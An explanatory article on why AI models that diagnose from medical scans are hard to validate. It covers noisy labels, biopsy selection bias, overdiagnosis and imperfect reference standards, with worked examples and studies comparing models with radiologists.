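# The reliability limits of AI diagnosis from medical scans when disease mechanisms are not fully known

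## How a model learns diagnosis from past scans

Diagnostic imaging AI is software that takes a medical scan, such as an X-ray, CT or MRI, and estimates whether the patient has a particular disease. Most of it is built by supervised learning. Developers collect past scans, each with the diagnosis someone gave it at the time (the label), and adjust a program (the model) until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. By June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI, 723 of them for radiology. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, repeats this count from Sivakumar and colleagues.

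A diagnostic model learns its rule from past scans rather than being given it by a person. For some diseases, a specialist could write down most of the rule because the disease mechanism, the causal chain from a biological process to what appears on a scan, is well known. For many others, researchers know only part of the chain, so there is no independent rule to check the model against, and trust in the model has to rest on tests. How much those tests can establish depends a good deal on what the model learns in training.

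### Training on one X-ray

CheXNeXt, a chest X-ray model from Stanford University, is a convenient example because Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018) published its settings in full in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*. It learned from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had extracted labels for 14 findings, including pneumonia, from the radiologists' written reports, with some errors. The design is old, but researchers still use it. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) evaluates several chest X-ray models built on the same 121-layer network.

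An X-ray in the archive might be labelled "pneumonia present". The computer resizes it to 512 by 512 pixels, which gives 262,144 brightness values. The network processes these values through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. In the early layers, small grids of weights slide across the whole picture, so the same local pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. CheXNeXt has 6,968,206 adjustable numbers. For each finding, the last layer produces a score $z$, which can be any number, and a fixed formula, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts it to a value between 0 and 1. If the pneumonia score for this X-ray is −0.85, $p$ is about 0.30.

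Next comes the error. With $y = 1$ for a positive label and $y = 0$ for a negative one, the usual measure is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Here $y = 1$, so the error is $-\log 0.30$, or 1.20 in natural logarithms. An output of 0.95 would have given an error of 0.05, and an output of 0.01, a confident mistake, would have given 4.6.

Calculus then gives, for every one of the seven million weights, the direction in which a small change would reduce this error. At the score itself the slope is simply $p - y$, here −0.70, which means that a higher score would help; the chain rule carries that back through the layers to each weight. Every weight takes a small step in its own helpful direction. If the steps together raised the score from −0.85 to −0.60, the same X-ray would now produce 0.35, and the error would fall to 1.04. (Real steps are usually smaller than that.)

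CheXNeXt started with weights from a network already trained to classify everyday photographs. It then processed X-rays eight at a time, going through the whole training set repeatedly. After each pass, its developers measured the error on a separate tuning set. They made smaller adjustments to the weights when that error stopped falling, and kept the version with the lowest tuning error. Each of the two stages of training took about 20 hours on a single graphics card, and the finished system averages the outputs of ten such networks.

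### What the lowest average error amounts to

Training lowers the network's average error on the archive, and no step in it refers to lungs or bacteria. If 100 scans in the archive are alike in every respect the network can compute, it has to produce the same output $q$ for all of them. If 30 of those scans have the label "pneumonia present", the average error on the group is $-0.3\log q - 0.7\log(1-q)$. This error is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.76 at $q = 0.1$, and it reaches its minimum, 0.61, at exactly $q = 0.3$. The best output is therefore the frequency of the label among scans that look the same to the network, written $p(\text{label} \mid \text{scan})$, the probability of the label given the scan in that archive.

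This is a general property of cross-entropy. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) proves it for models that can represent the true probabilities. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that real models rarely meet this condition because their capacity is limited, and that training finds only an approximate minimum. In their example, one class is spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line and the other evenly between −1 and 3, in equal numbers. The true probability of belonging to the higher class is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression, a simple model that can only draw a smooth S-shaped curve, cannot match these steps even when it minimises cross-entropy perfectly.

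Outputs also depart from true probabilities for a second, deliberate reason. Most findings are rare, so developers often make errors on positive cases count for more. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), which describes an earlier version of CheXNeXt, multiplied the error on each pneumonia case by the share of negatives in the archive, and the error on each negative case by the share of positives. If 2% of an archive had the label, a positive would weigh 49 times as much as a negative, and the total error would be lowest when a scan whose true probability is 2% gets an output of 0.5. CheXNeXt also weighted its errors by class. Such outputs can still put patients in the right order of risk, but they need correction before they can be read as probabilities.

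Ordinary training lets a model use any feature that correlates with the label on average, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a useful feature in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered everyday photographs by amounts too small to see, so that an existing classifier mistook, for example, a dog for a cat, and then relabelled each picture to match the classifier's mistake. A new network trained on these pictures, which all looked mislabelled to a person, still classified normal, unaltered photographs with good accuracy. Since the visible content gave no useful guide to the labels, the network must have learned from patterns that people do not notice. The experiment shows that a model can classify ordinary test pictures accurately using patterns no human reader would recognise, but not how often hospital models do so. In medical scans, some of those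 patterns may be real signs of disease, and others may be shortcuts, features that predict the label in the archive without being signs of the disease.

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a model reads scans from 1,000 people. A reference standard, the procedure (such as a biopsy) used to determine the correct answer in a test, finds the disease in 100 of them.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
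|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the scan | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model clears the scan | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Prevalence is the share of the whole group with the disease, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. A patient with a flagged scan will care most about the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is 80 of 170, or 47%. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor guide when disease is rare, because a program that cleared everybody would be right 900 times out of 1,000 but miss every case.

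Positive predictive value rises and falls with prevalence, even if the model stays the same. If 1% of the people in a screening programme have the disease, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity will flag 80 of the 100 who are ill in every 10,000 screened, but also 990 of the 9,900 who are not. Its positive predictive value is then only 7.5%. CheXNeXt's developers chose their 420 test X-rays so that at least 50, or about 12%, had each label. A predictive value calculated from such a set is a poor guide to the value in a clinic with a different mix of patients.

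All of these figures also depend on a threshold, the output above which the model flags a scan. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random disease-free one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ordering. If two diseased patients score 0.8 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the diseased patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. CheXNeXt's AUC ranged from 0.704 for emphysema to 0.944 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it would not change if every output were halved, and it can be high for a screening tool whose alarms are mostly false.

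### Go has rules and patients do not

Other AI systems have far surpassed human ability without training on records of human decisions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of each game and started with random moves. By playing against itself, it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

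A Go program can generate as many new games as its hardware allows, each with a correct result, because the rules determine which positions can follow a move and who has won at the end. If the program evaluates a position incorrectly, it can play the position out and lose, which exposes the error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, lists dependence on a perfect model or precise rules as a limitation of these methods.

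Medicine has no simulator that can generate new patients with correct diagnoses, because it would have to contain the disease mechanism, which is not fully known. Image generators can now produce chest X-rays from a written description, but they learn to do so from existing scans. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) describes a generator trained on about 960,000 pairs of images and text from existing collections, including ChestX-ray14. An artificial "pneumonia" X-ray from such a system resembles the X-rays that already had that label. It may be useful as extra training material, but it cannot reveal that the labels were wrong.

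The same archive has to serve for both training and testing. For the 14-finding version of CheXNet, the developers split it at random into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, with no patient in more than one part. This is good practice and helps detect a model that has merely memorised individual patients, but it does not detect an association that runs through the whole archive for some local reason, because the test portion contains it too. For CheXNeXt, the team used the majority vote of three specialist chest radiologists as the reference standard for its 420 test images. This is a better standard than labels that software extracts from reports, though the radiologists were still judging the same images, without the patient's history.

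### How much is known about the disease

This problem is much more serious for some diagnoses than for others. A displaced fracture is among the easiest cases. Bone absorbs more X-rays than the tissue around it, so when a bone breaks and the ends shift, its outline on the image has a step or a gap. Anyone with training can tell from the image whether the model was right. Engineers can also say in advance which alterations to the image should change the model's answer and which should not. The model may still fail, but people can find its failures by checking individual scans.

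Early cancers are a harder case because doctors can't reliably tell whether a particular small tumour would ever have harmed the patient, even though radiologists know a fair amount about why tumours show up on scans and pathologists can examine the cells under a microscope. Some small tumours never would, but doctors usually treat the cancers they find, so no one sees how most of them would have developed without treatment. A model can therefore become very good at predicting whether a pathologist will diagnose cancer but add little about whether the patient needs treatment.

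*AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology* (Kong and Ban, 2026) reviews attempts to infer the molecular state of ovarian, endometrial and cervical cancers from scans. Some of the proposed explanations for how molecular changes affect a scan are more complete than others. For one kind of ovarian cancer, the explanation is fairly complete: the cells cannot repair their DNA properly, the tumour evolves quickly, parts of it outgrow their blood supply and die, and the scan shows an irregular shape with an uneven texture. The explanation is much looser for cervical cancers with DNA methylation, a chemical change that switches genes off. The resulting tissue might let water move more freely, which would raise one MRI measurement, or the cells might multiply, which would lower it. Because the hypothesis allows for either result, it is of little use for detecting that a model has learned the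 wrong thing. Of the five molecular features in the review's summary table, three have reached validation on past patients and two are still preclinical hypotheses. The table's accuracy figures come from tissue slides, cell samples and liquid biopsies rather than scans, although the review also cites separate studies that predict some of the features from MRI.

Psychiatric diagnosis from brain scans is an extreme case because there is no agreed change in the brain that an individual patient's scan should show. Clinicians diagnose depression or schizophrenia from interviews and behaviour, so the label a model learns from records a judgement about symptoms. A model that predicts this label better than chance may have detected the illness, but it may equally have detected the effects of medication or a tendency to move in the scanner, and looking at the image cannot settle which.

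### Alex London's argument from medical practice

The main reply to these worries is that doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and are still not certain why it works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, quotes his conclusion that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine, and an experienced doctor's judgement is often of this kind.

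London also argues that relying on plausible mechanisms has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations, on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. If theories of disease are this unreliable, requiring every model to be explicable may protect patients less than it appears to. Where the explicable model is less accurate, some patients will get a worse diagnosis because of this requirement.

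London would require developers to test a model on several datasets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and to look for conditions in which it becomes inaccurate. They would also have to compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time and measure outcomes that matter to them. Hospitals could use the model only for the exact task on which it passed these tests, and would have to keep auditing it.

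London uses a well-known example to show why the exact task matters. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. These patients did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care saved them. London says the model correctly forecast deaths under normal practice. Using it to decide who could safely go without intensive care would have been dangerous, and testing only its forecasts would not have revealed the danger.

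Critics accept the need for testing but dispute the comparison between diagnostic models and drugs. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call the comparison misguided. They think a diagnostic model is less like a tablet than like a radiography machine, which only specialists may operate because its users have to understand how it can fail. They add that explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before an expensive trial. They concede, however, that when a heat map (a picture of the regions that contributed most to an output) highlights a kidney, this does not show that the model responded to the kidney as such. For images, explanation is therefore a weak substitute for testing, and London's emphasis on testing still holds.

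The more damaging objection is that a single good trial supports less for a model than for a drug. The review that quotes London also quotes a rebuttal that researchers often take the results of a drug trial to hold outside the trial, but a model's performance may fall even at another hospital in the same city. This seems right, because an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule wherever a patient swallows it, whereas a model's input changes with the scanner and the patients. London's conditions, which include several data sets and continuing audits, partly answer the objection, but his argument justifies very little until somebody has done that testing. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, found that there had been very few controlled trials and warned that such trials raise methodological problems of their own. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*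 repeats a count of FDA-authorised devices in which 717 radiology devices had documentation available, and developers had tested 33 of those prospectively, about 5%.

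## What the labels in hospital archives record

All of these tests compare a model's answers with recorded diagnoses, so an error in the record becomes an error in the test. The diagnoses usually come from the radiologist's written report, a new reading of the scan by experts, a biopsy, or the patient's later history. None of these is a perfect record of whether the patient has the disease, and each leaves some patients out.

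### Diagnoses mined from written reports

Written reports are the easiest source of labels to obtain, because hospitals already have one for almost every scan. To label the large public chest X-ray collections, developers used programs that search each report for disease names and are designed to detect when the radiologist mentions a disease only to rule it out. The programs often get this wrong. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 X-rays from a Boston hospital. The radiologist concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the program labelled the X-ray as pneumonia.

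Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check the labels on 120 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, a similar collection from Stanford. Each set had 20 X-rays for each of six labels. One radiologist agreed with 52% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and the other with 59%, and both agreed with about half of the CheXpert labels. For pneumonia in CheXpert, they agreed with only 35% and 15%. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 of the CheXpert X-rays, and the original report supported the rejection in 64 of those cases, so most of the errors arose when the reports were converted into labels. The sample is small, and because it has equal numbers of X-rays for each label, the overall percentages do not apply to either archive as a whole.

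Better text software would solve only part of the problem. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner compared labels with images in ChestX-ray14, the collection that CheXNeXt learned from. He looked at 50 X-rays for each label and accepted the label if the finding was even plausibly visible. The collection's creators had tested their labeling program on another set of reports and found that its labels were right 100% of the time for an enlarged heart and 96% for lung nodules. Oakden-Rayner could see the enlarged heart in 70% of cases and the nodule in 76%. He blames the reports themselves. A radiologist may write only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray, or leave out a finding that the referring doctor already knows about. In either case, the report doesn't contain the finding, so a program can't extract it.

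The worst label was "emphysema", which was right in 14% of cases. Doctors use the word for damaged lung tissue and for air trapped under the skin, and 86% of the X-rays with this label showed air under the skin. This may partly explain why CheXNeXt had its lowest AUC for emphysema when radiologists supplied the reference standard. Other errors are cruder. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that PadChest, a Spanish collection, includes an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

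### New readings by experts

Experts can avoid relying on the text of written reports by looking at the scans again. This is expensive, so they usually label a few hundred scans, too few to include many patients with rare diseases. They also tend to work without the patient's history, and they disagree with each other.

The usual measure of disagreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two readers would reach by luck:

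$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two readers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each reader calls 10% of X-rays positive at random, they will still agree on 82% of them, because most of the time both say "negative". Observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, two consultant radiologists in Cambridge labelled 650 chest X-rays without seeing the reports, and separately labelled the 650 reports without seeing the X-rays. The study measured their agreement with a version of kappa that gives partial credit when one reader is uncertain. On the images, kappa ranged from 0.15 for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) to 0.67 for fluid around the lung. On the reports, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

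Two people who read the same sentence in a report will mostly agree on what it means, whether or not it is true, so their agreement doesn't show that reports make better labels. Kappa between report readers was highest, at 0.94, for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. Yet the kappa between the reports and the final image labels for consolidation was only about 0.22. The senior radiologist who settled disagreements over the images thought the missing patient history explained many of the disagreements. A hospital radiologist who knows why the patient came in can choose between "consolidation" and the vaguer "opacity", whereas someone who has only the image often can't.

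Across 12 findings, 59% of the positive image labels were negative in the reports, and 40% of the positive report labels were negative on the images. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) describes a similar comparison of 1,000 chest X-rays, in which image reviewers found nothing abnormal in 194 cases that report readers had labelled abnormal. Labels also depend on which section of a report is read. When the Cambridge radiologists labelled 735 MIMIC-CXR cases, agreement between labels from the "Findings" and "Impression" sections of the same reports had an average kappa of 0.31.

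The choice of label can also change which model looks best. For atelectasis, the model that ranked first against the Cambridge report labels ranked ninth against the image labels. The Cambridge team considers image labels better for testing what a model can detect in an image and report labels better for testing whether it matches a doctor's conclusion in context, and does not regard either kind as correct in general. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that a model trained on inconsistent labels may reproduce a hospital's documentation habits, which can also change over time.

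### Biopsy and the people who never have one

In a biopsy, a doctor removes some tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. This gives much more direct evidence of disease than a shadow on an X-ray, and it is the usual reference standard for cancer. But doctors take biopsies only from people they already suspect of having the disease, a practice called selective verification, so the archive has good evidence about suspicious cases and very little about everyone else.

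*The importance of early detection of calcifications associated with breast cancer* reports that 63,895 women had mammograms in one region of the Dutch screening programme between 2003 and 2014. The programme recalled 3,792 of them, about 6%, for further tests, and 979 of these had breast cancer. Another 413 had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. The other 59,690 women count as healthy because nobody found anything on their mammograms.

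If the reference standard were "cancer found after recall", the radiologists in this programme would have a sensitivity of 100%, because every woman they cleared would count as cancer-free. With interval cancers included, they found 979 of 1,392 cancers, or 70%. Even that figure is correct only if none of the 59,690 women had an undetected tumour.

An AI system tested on old mammograms is at a disadvantage against the radiologists who first read them. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* explains that when the system flagged a woman whom the radiologists had cleared, she had no further tests, because the comparison was retrospective. If she had cancer, the system's correct alarm counted as false unless the cancer was found later. The same bias affects any comparison between models and experts that relies on such records,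 because the experts' decisions helped determine who was diagnosed.

### Adamson and Welch on early cancer

Even when every patient has a biopsy, the result may not settle what patients want to know. Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist at Dell Medical School in Texas, and H. Gilbert Welch, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, argued this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. They said cancer diagnosis has no gold standard, meaning a reference that can be treated as the truth.

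Adamson and Welch's main point, quoted in Healthcare IT News, is that "cancer" has two meanings. To patients and their doctors, it means a tumour that will cause symptoms and eventually death if untreated, so it is a prediction. Pathologists define it by how cells and the surrounding tissue look at one moment. Adamson and Welch expect models trained on pathologists' labels to be more consistent than people, but say "they won't necessarily be closer to the truth" about which tumours are dangerous.

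Pathologists also disagree about appearance. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, an evidence review, describes a US study by Elmore and colleagues in which 115 pathologists read biopsies from a set of 240 breast lesions. Overall agreement on the diagnosis was 75.3%, and the errors were concentrated near the border between categories. The pathologists called plainly benign tissue DCIS (ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts) only 2.2% of the time, compared with 17.1% for lesions with atypia, which have some abnormal cells but not enough for that diagnosis. The review also found that pathologists misclassified at most 3.2% of benign lesions as DCIS in samples chosen without regard to difficulty, but up to 34% in samples of cases that doctors had sent for a second opinion. The label is therefore fairly dependable for most breast biopsies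 and least dependable for the small, early lesions that screening is meant to find.

Adamson and Welch's greater concern is overdiagnosis, the detection of an abnormality that meets the pathological definition of cancer but would never have caused symptoms or death. Unlike a false alarm, an overdiagnosed cancer is confirmed by biopsy, so it counts as a success in every accuracy table. Suppose that 100 women have cancer according to biopsy, and that 80 of the cancers are dangerous and 20 harmless. One model finds 76 of the dangerous cancers and 4 of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 80%. A second model finds 70 dangerous cancers and all 20 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 90%. The second model would rank higher, although it misses six more dangerous cancers and would lead to unnecessary treatment for 16 more women.

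They predict that AI will make overdiagnosis worse by finding subtler abnormalities, which lead to more biopsies and more borderline decisions for pathologists. Whether this happens depends on how hospitals use the systems, so studies of old scans cannot settle the question. Randomised screening trials, such as the MASAI trial in Sweden, are better suited to answering it.

Adamson and Welch propose having a diverse panel of pathologists read each biopsy used in training, and giving the model three labels: everyone says cancer, everyone says not cancer, and the panel disagrees. Cancer World's *artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* adds that patients whose biopsies divide the panel might receive more cautious treatment. This deals well with disagreement about appearance, but does much less to distinguish lesions that meet the definition of cancer from lesions that cause harm, because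 a panel can agree unanimously that a harmless lesion meets the definition. The proposal would help with overdiagnosis if disputed lesions also tended to be the harmless ones. Adamson and Welch suggest this in Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, where they write that patients should be more optimistic when pathologists disagree, but they give no figures there to support it.

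### Outcomes after treatment

Scans can be labelled with the patient's outcome, such as death, instead of the microscope findings. Because treatment changes who dies, these labels do not reliably show which tumours would kill if left untreated.

Suppose that 60 of 100 small tumours would be fatal without treatment and 40 would not. Doctors treat all 100 patients and cure 48 of the 60, so the archive records 12 deaths and 88 survivors. Labelling every survivor's tumour "harmless" would be wrong for 48 patients, while labelling all 100 tumours "dangerous" from their biopsies would be wrong for only 40. A model trained on these deaths would learn to recognise tumours that resist treatment. It would rate a deadly but curable tumour as safe, much as Caruana's model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk.

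Developers could train only on untreated patients instead, but these are an unusual group. Some were too frail for surgery and may have died of something else before the tumour could harm them. Others had tumours that their doctors thought were safe. Assigning patients at random to treatment or monitoring would remove this bias, but doctors can ethically do it only when they are unsure whether treatment helps, which rules out the tumours that look most dangerous.

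Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis in a population by comparing a screened group with a similar unscreened one. If the screened group still has more cancers after many years, some of the extra ones would probably never have been found without screening. This gives a rate for the group but does not identify which tumours were harmless, so researchers cannot use it to label individual scans for a model.

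Outcome labels work much better for people who went untreated because doctors found nothing. When a woman has a clear mammogram and develops an interval cancer 18 months later, no treatment in between has affected the outcome. Later outcomes are therefore good evidence of missed cancers, but they reveal little about which treated cancers needed treatment.

### Testing against an imperfect reference

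Errors in the reference standard can make a model look worse or better than it is. Suppose 10% of 100,000 people have a disease. A model has a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%, while the reference standard has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%. Suppose first that their errors are independent. Among people with the disease, the model is then equally likely to be wrong whether or not the reference standard is, and the same is true among people without it.

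| True state and reference result | People | Model flags | Model clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, reference positive | 8,500 | 8,075 | 425 |
| Diseased, reference negative | 1,500 | 1,425 | 75 |
| Disease-free, reference positive | 1,800 | 90 | 1,710 |
| Disease-free, reference negative | 88,200 | 4,410 | 83,790 |

The people running the test can see the reference result but not whether each person actually has the disease. They count 8,500 + 1,800 = 10,300 people as diseased, of whom the model flagged 8,075 + 90 = 8,165, so the apparent sensitivity is 79.3%. They count 1,500 + 88,200 = 89,700 people as disease-free, of whom the model cleared 75 + 83,790 = 83,865, so the apparent specificity is 93.5%.

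In general, with prevalence $\pi$, true sensitivity and specificity $Se$ and $Sp$ for the model, and $Se_r$ and $Sp_r$ for the reference:

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{\pi\,Se\,Se_r + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)(1-Sp_r)}{\pi\,Se_r + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_r)}$$

$$\text{apparent specificity} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,Sp\,Sp_r + \pi(1-Se)(1-Se_r)}{(1-\pi)\,Sp_r + \pi(1-Se_r)}$$

The reference's false positives cause most of the apparent loss in sensitivity. The model appears to miss 2,135 diseased people, but 1,710 of them are healthy and the model correctly cleared them. The effect is far stronger for rare diseases. At a prevalence of 1%, the same model and reference would give an apparent sensitivity of 32%. At 10%, even a perfect model would have an apparent sensitivity of 82.5%.

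If a second model learned to reproduce the reference exactly, including its mistakes, it would flag the same 10,300 people and clear the same 89,700, so its apparent sensitivity and specificity would both be 100%. Its true sensitivity would be 85%, because it would flag 8,500 of the 10,000 people with the disease, and its true specificity would be 98%, because it would clear 88,200 of the 90,000 without it. It would miss 1,500 people with the disease, compared with 500 for the first model. Some clinics might still prefer it because it would raise fewer false alarms, but they couldn't make that choice sensibly from scores of 79% and 100%.

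No real model copies a reference perfectly, because it cannot predict a radiologist's momentary slips from the image. A model can, however, learn a systematic error, such as labelling air under the skin as emphysema. Oakden-Rayner points out that when the test labels come from the same procedure as the training labels, such a model scores well and the error goes unnoticed. Real references contain both kinds of error, so no one can tell from a score alone whether it is too low or too high. If the errors were independent and the team knew how accurate the reference was, it could correct the score, but measuring the reference's accuracy would require a better reference.

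### Ways to improve the labels

The simplest way to improve the labels is to have several readers label each scan. If three readers each miss 15% of cases independently, a majority vote lowers the miss rate to 6.1%, because at least two of them have to miss the same case. This reduces errors from slips of attention, but if all three miss the same cases because the sign is not visible on the scan, the miss rate stays at 15%.

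Adjudication, in which a senior expert or a discussion settles disagreements, produces a single answer but can hide how arbitrary that answer is. In the Cambridge study, the senior radiologist's final labels for atelectasis closely matched a rule that counted the finding as present if either of two radiologists saw it (kappa about 0.90), but agreed much less with a rule that required both to see it (kappa 0.21). The senior radiologist must therefore have sided mostly with whoever saw the finding, and a more sceptical adjudicator could have produced a very different reference standard from the same X-rays.

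Some diagnoses come from a panel of pathologists instead of one. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* describes three experts who first read each slide alone, then discussed their disagreements at a shared microscope until they agreed on a diagnosis. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* used a similar three-expert consensus on 240 biopsies to label data for a model. Such discussion catches oversights, but some lesions remain in dispute. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* covers ten British and Irish biopsies that 13 national experts reviewed after local groups of pathologists had failed to agree on them.

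Developers can also keep the disagreement in the label. If six of ten pathologists call a lesion cancer, developers can train the model towards 0.6 instead of rounding up to 1, and cross-entropy loss works the same way with this target. Rafferty and Rajan favour keeping uncertainty in the labels, but note that researchers have not agreed on how to do it. A model trained this way estimates the share of pathologists who would say "cancer", which is easy to mistake for the chance that the lesion will harm the patient, though the two may differ.

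Longer follow-up finds some of the cancers that selective verification misses. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a review of AI in mammography, found a cancer prevalence of 0.64% to 0.71% in studies that counted only cancers found at screening, and 0.71% to 1.22% in studies that followed women for another 12 or 24 months and included interval cancers, though the populations also differed. But the longer the follow-up, the harder it is to tell whether a cancer was already visible on the original scan or grew afterwards, and some cancers found at the next round of screening are overdiagnosed. A team that wants ten years of follow-up also has to test its model on scans that are ten years old.

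## Why models outscore experts on test cases

Diagnostic models often match or outscore specialists when both read the same archived scans. Errors in the reference standard can account for part of the gap. Models also have real advantages over human readers, and a test's design can exaggerate or hide those advantages.

### What a model can do better than a reader

The most obvious advantage models have is the number of examples they learn from. Harrison.Rad 1.5, an X-ray model from Harrison.ai, learned from about 6.5 million studies (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026, *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*). A radiologist who read 100 X-rays a day, 250 days a year, would need 260 years to read that many. People learn far more from each example, so the raw count overstates the model's advantage, but no radiologist will ever see as many cases of an uncommon fracture.

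A model doesn't tire either. A conventional detector gives the same image the same score at any hour, whereas fatigue makes radiologists less accurate.

Models can also combine many faint signs consistently. Suppose each of $n$ features separates diseased from healthy patients only slightly, with an AUC of $\text{AUC}_1$. If the features are independent within each group and follow normal distributions with equal spread, the best combination of them has an AUC of

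$$\text{AUC}_n = \Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ten features with an AUC of 0.60 each, barely better than chance, combine to give 0.79, and 25 of them give 0.90. A radiologist could reasonably dismiss every one of those features. Real features overlap, so the gain is smaller in practice, but a network can weigh thousands of them in the same way on every scan.

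Finally, a model can learn from outcomes that the original reader did not know, such as interval cancers. Developers can label the earlier scan with the later diagnosis and train on it, so the model may learn to recognise signs that radiologists have been overlooking.

### Mammograms and prostate MRI

In one of the best-known early comparisons, McKinney and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2020 that a Google mammography model had a higher AUC than each of six radiologists who read the same American cases. Its AUC was 11.5 percentage points above their average. The cases were archived, so the model's output did not affect any patient's care.

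Later comparisons used far more readers. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, published in 2024, compared an AI system with 62 radiologists from 45 centres in 20 countries. The radiologists read 400 prostate MRI examinations and scored them with PI-RADS, a five-point scale of how suspicious an area looks. The reference standard combined biopsy results with at least three years of follow-up. The AI system had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists 0.86, according to *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*, a review. With its threshold set to match the radiologists' specificity of 57.7%, the system found 6.8% more clinically significant cancers, meaning those that pathologists grade as intermediate risk or higher.

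The model outperformed radiologists who read the scans under study conditions. The same study also compared it with the readings radiologists had made during each patient's care, when they had the patient's history and could consult colleagues. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* reports that the model was not shown to be non-inferior to those readings, which means the study could not rule out that it was worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

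The successor study, SCARLET-1, appeared in *Radiology* in October 2026. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist Assessment* (Hall, 2026) reports that the study's model, PI-CAI-2B, was trained on 18,471 examinations. The researchers tested it on three groups of men from other trials: 476 with suspected cancer in the PRIME trial (AUC 0.86), 1,108 from a Swedish screening trial (AUC 0.89) and 390 from a British one (AUC 0.84). The model agreed with the standard-of-care diagnosis for 83% of patients in the PRIME group, compared with 67.4% for radiologists, and for 87.7% in the British group, compared with 72.8% for radiologists.

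The study's protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), gives reasons to read these gaps of about 15 points cautiously. The researchers planned to estimate the radiologists' figure from the 62 readers in the 2024 study, adjusting for the different share of men with cancer, instead of having a new panel read the new scans. They also planned to measure agreement with the standard-of-care diagnosis because they could not measure accuracy. Men with a negative MRI rarely have a biopsy, so about 33% of the PRIME patients, 67% of the Swedish ones and 59% of the British ones had no biopsy or follow-up to settle the diagnosis. For men without a biopsy, the standard-of-care diagnosis was the consensus of at least two specialist radiologists.

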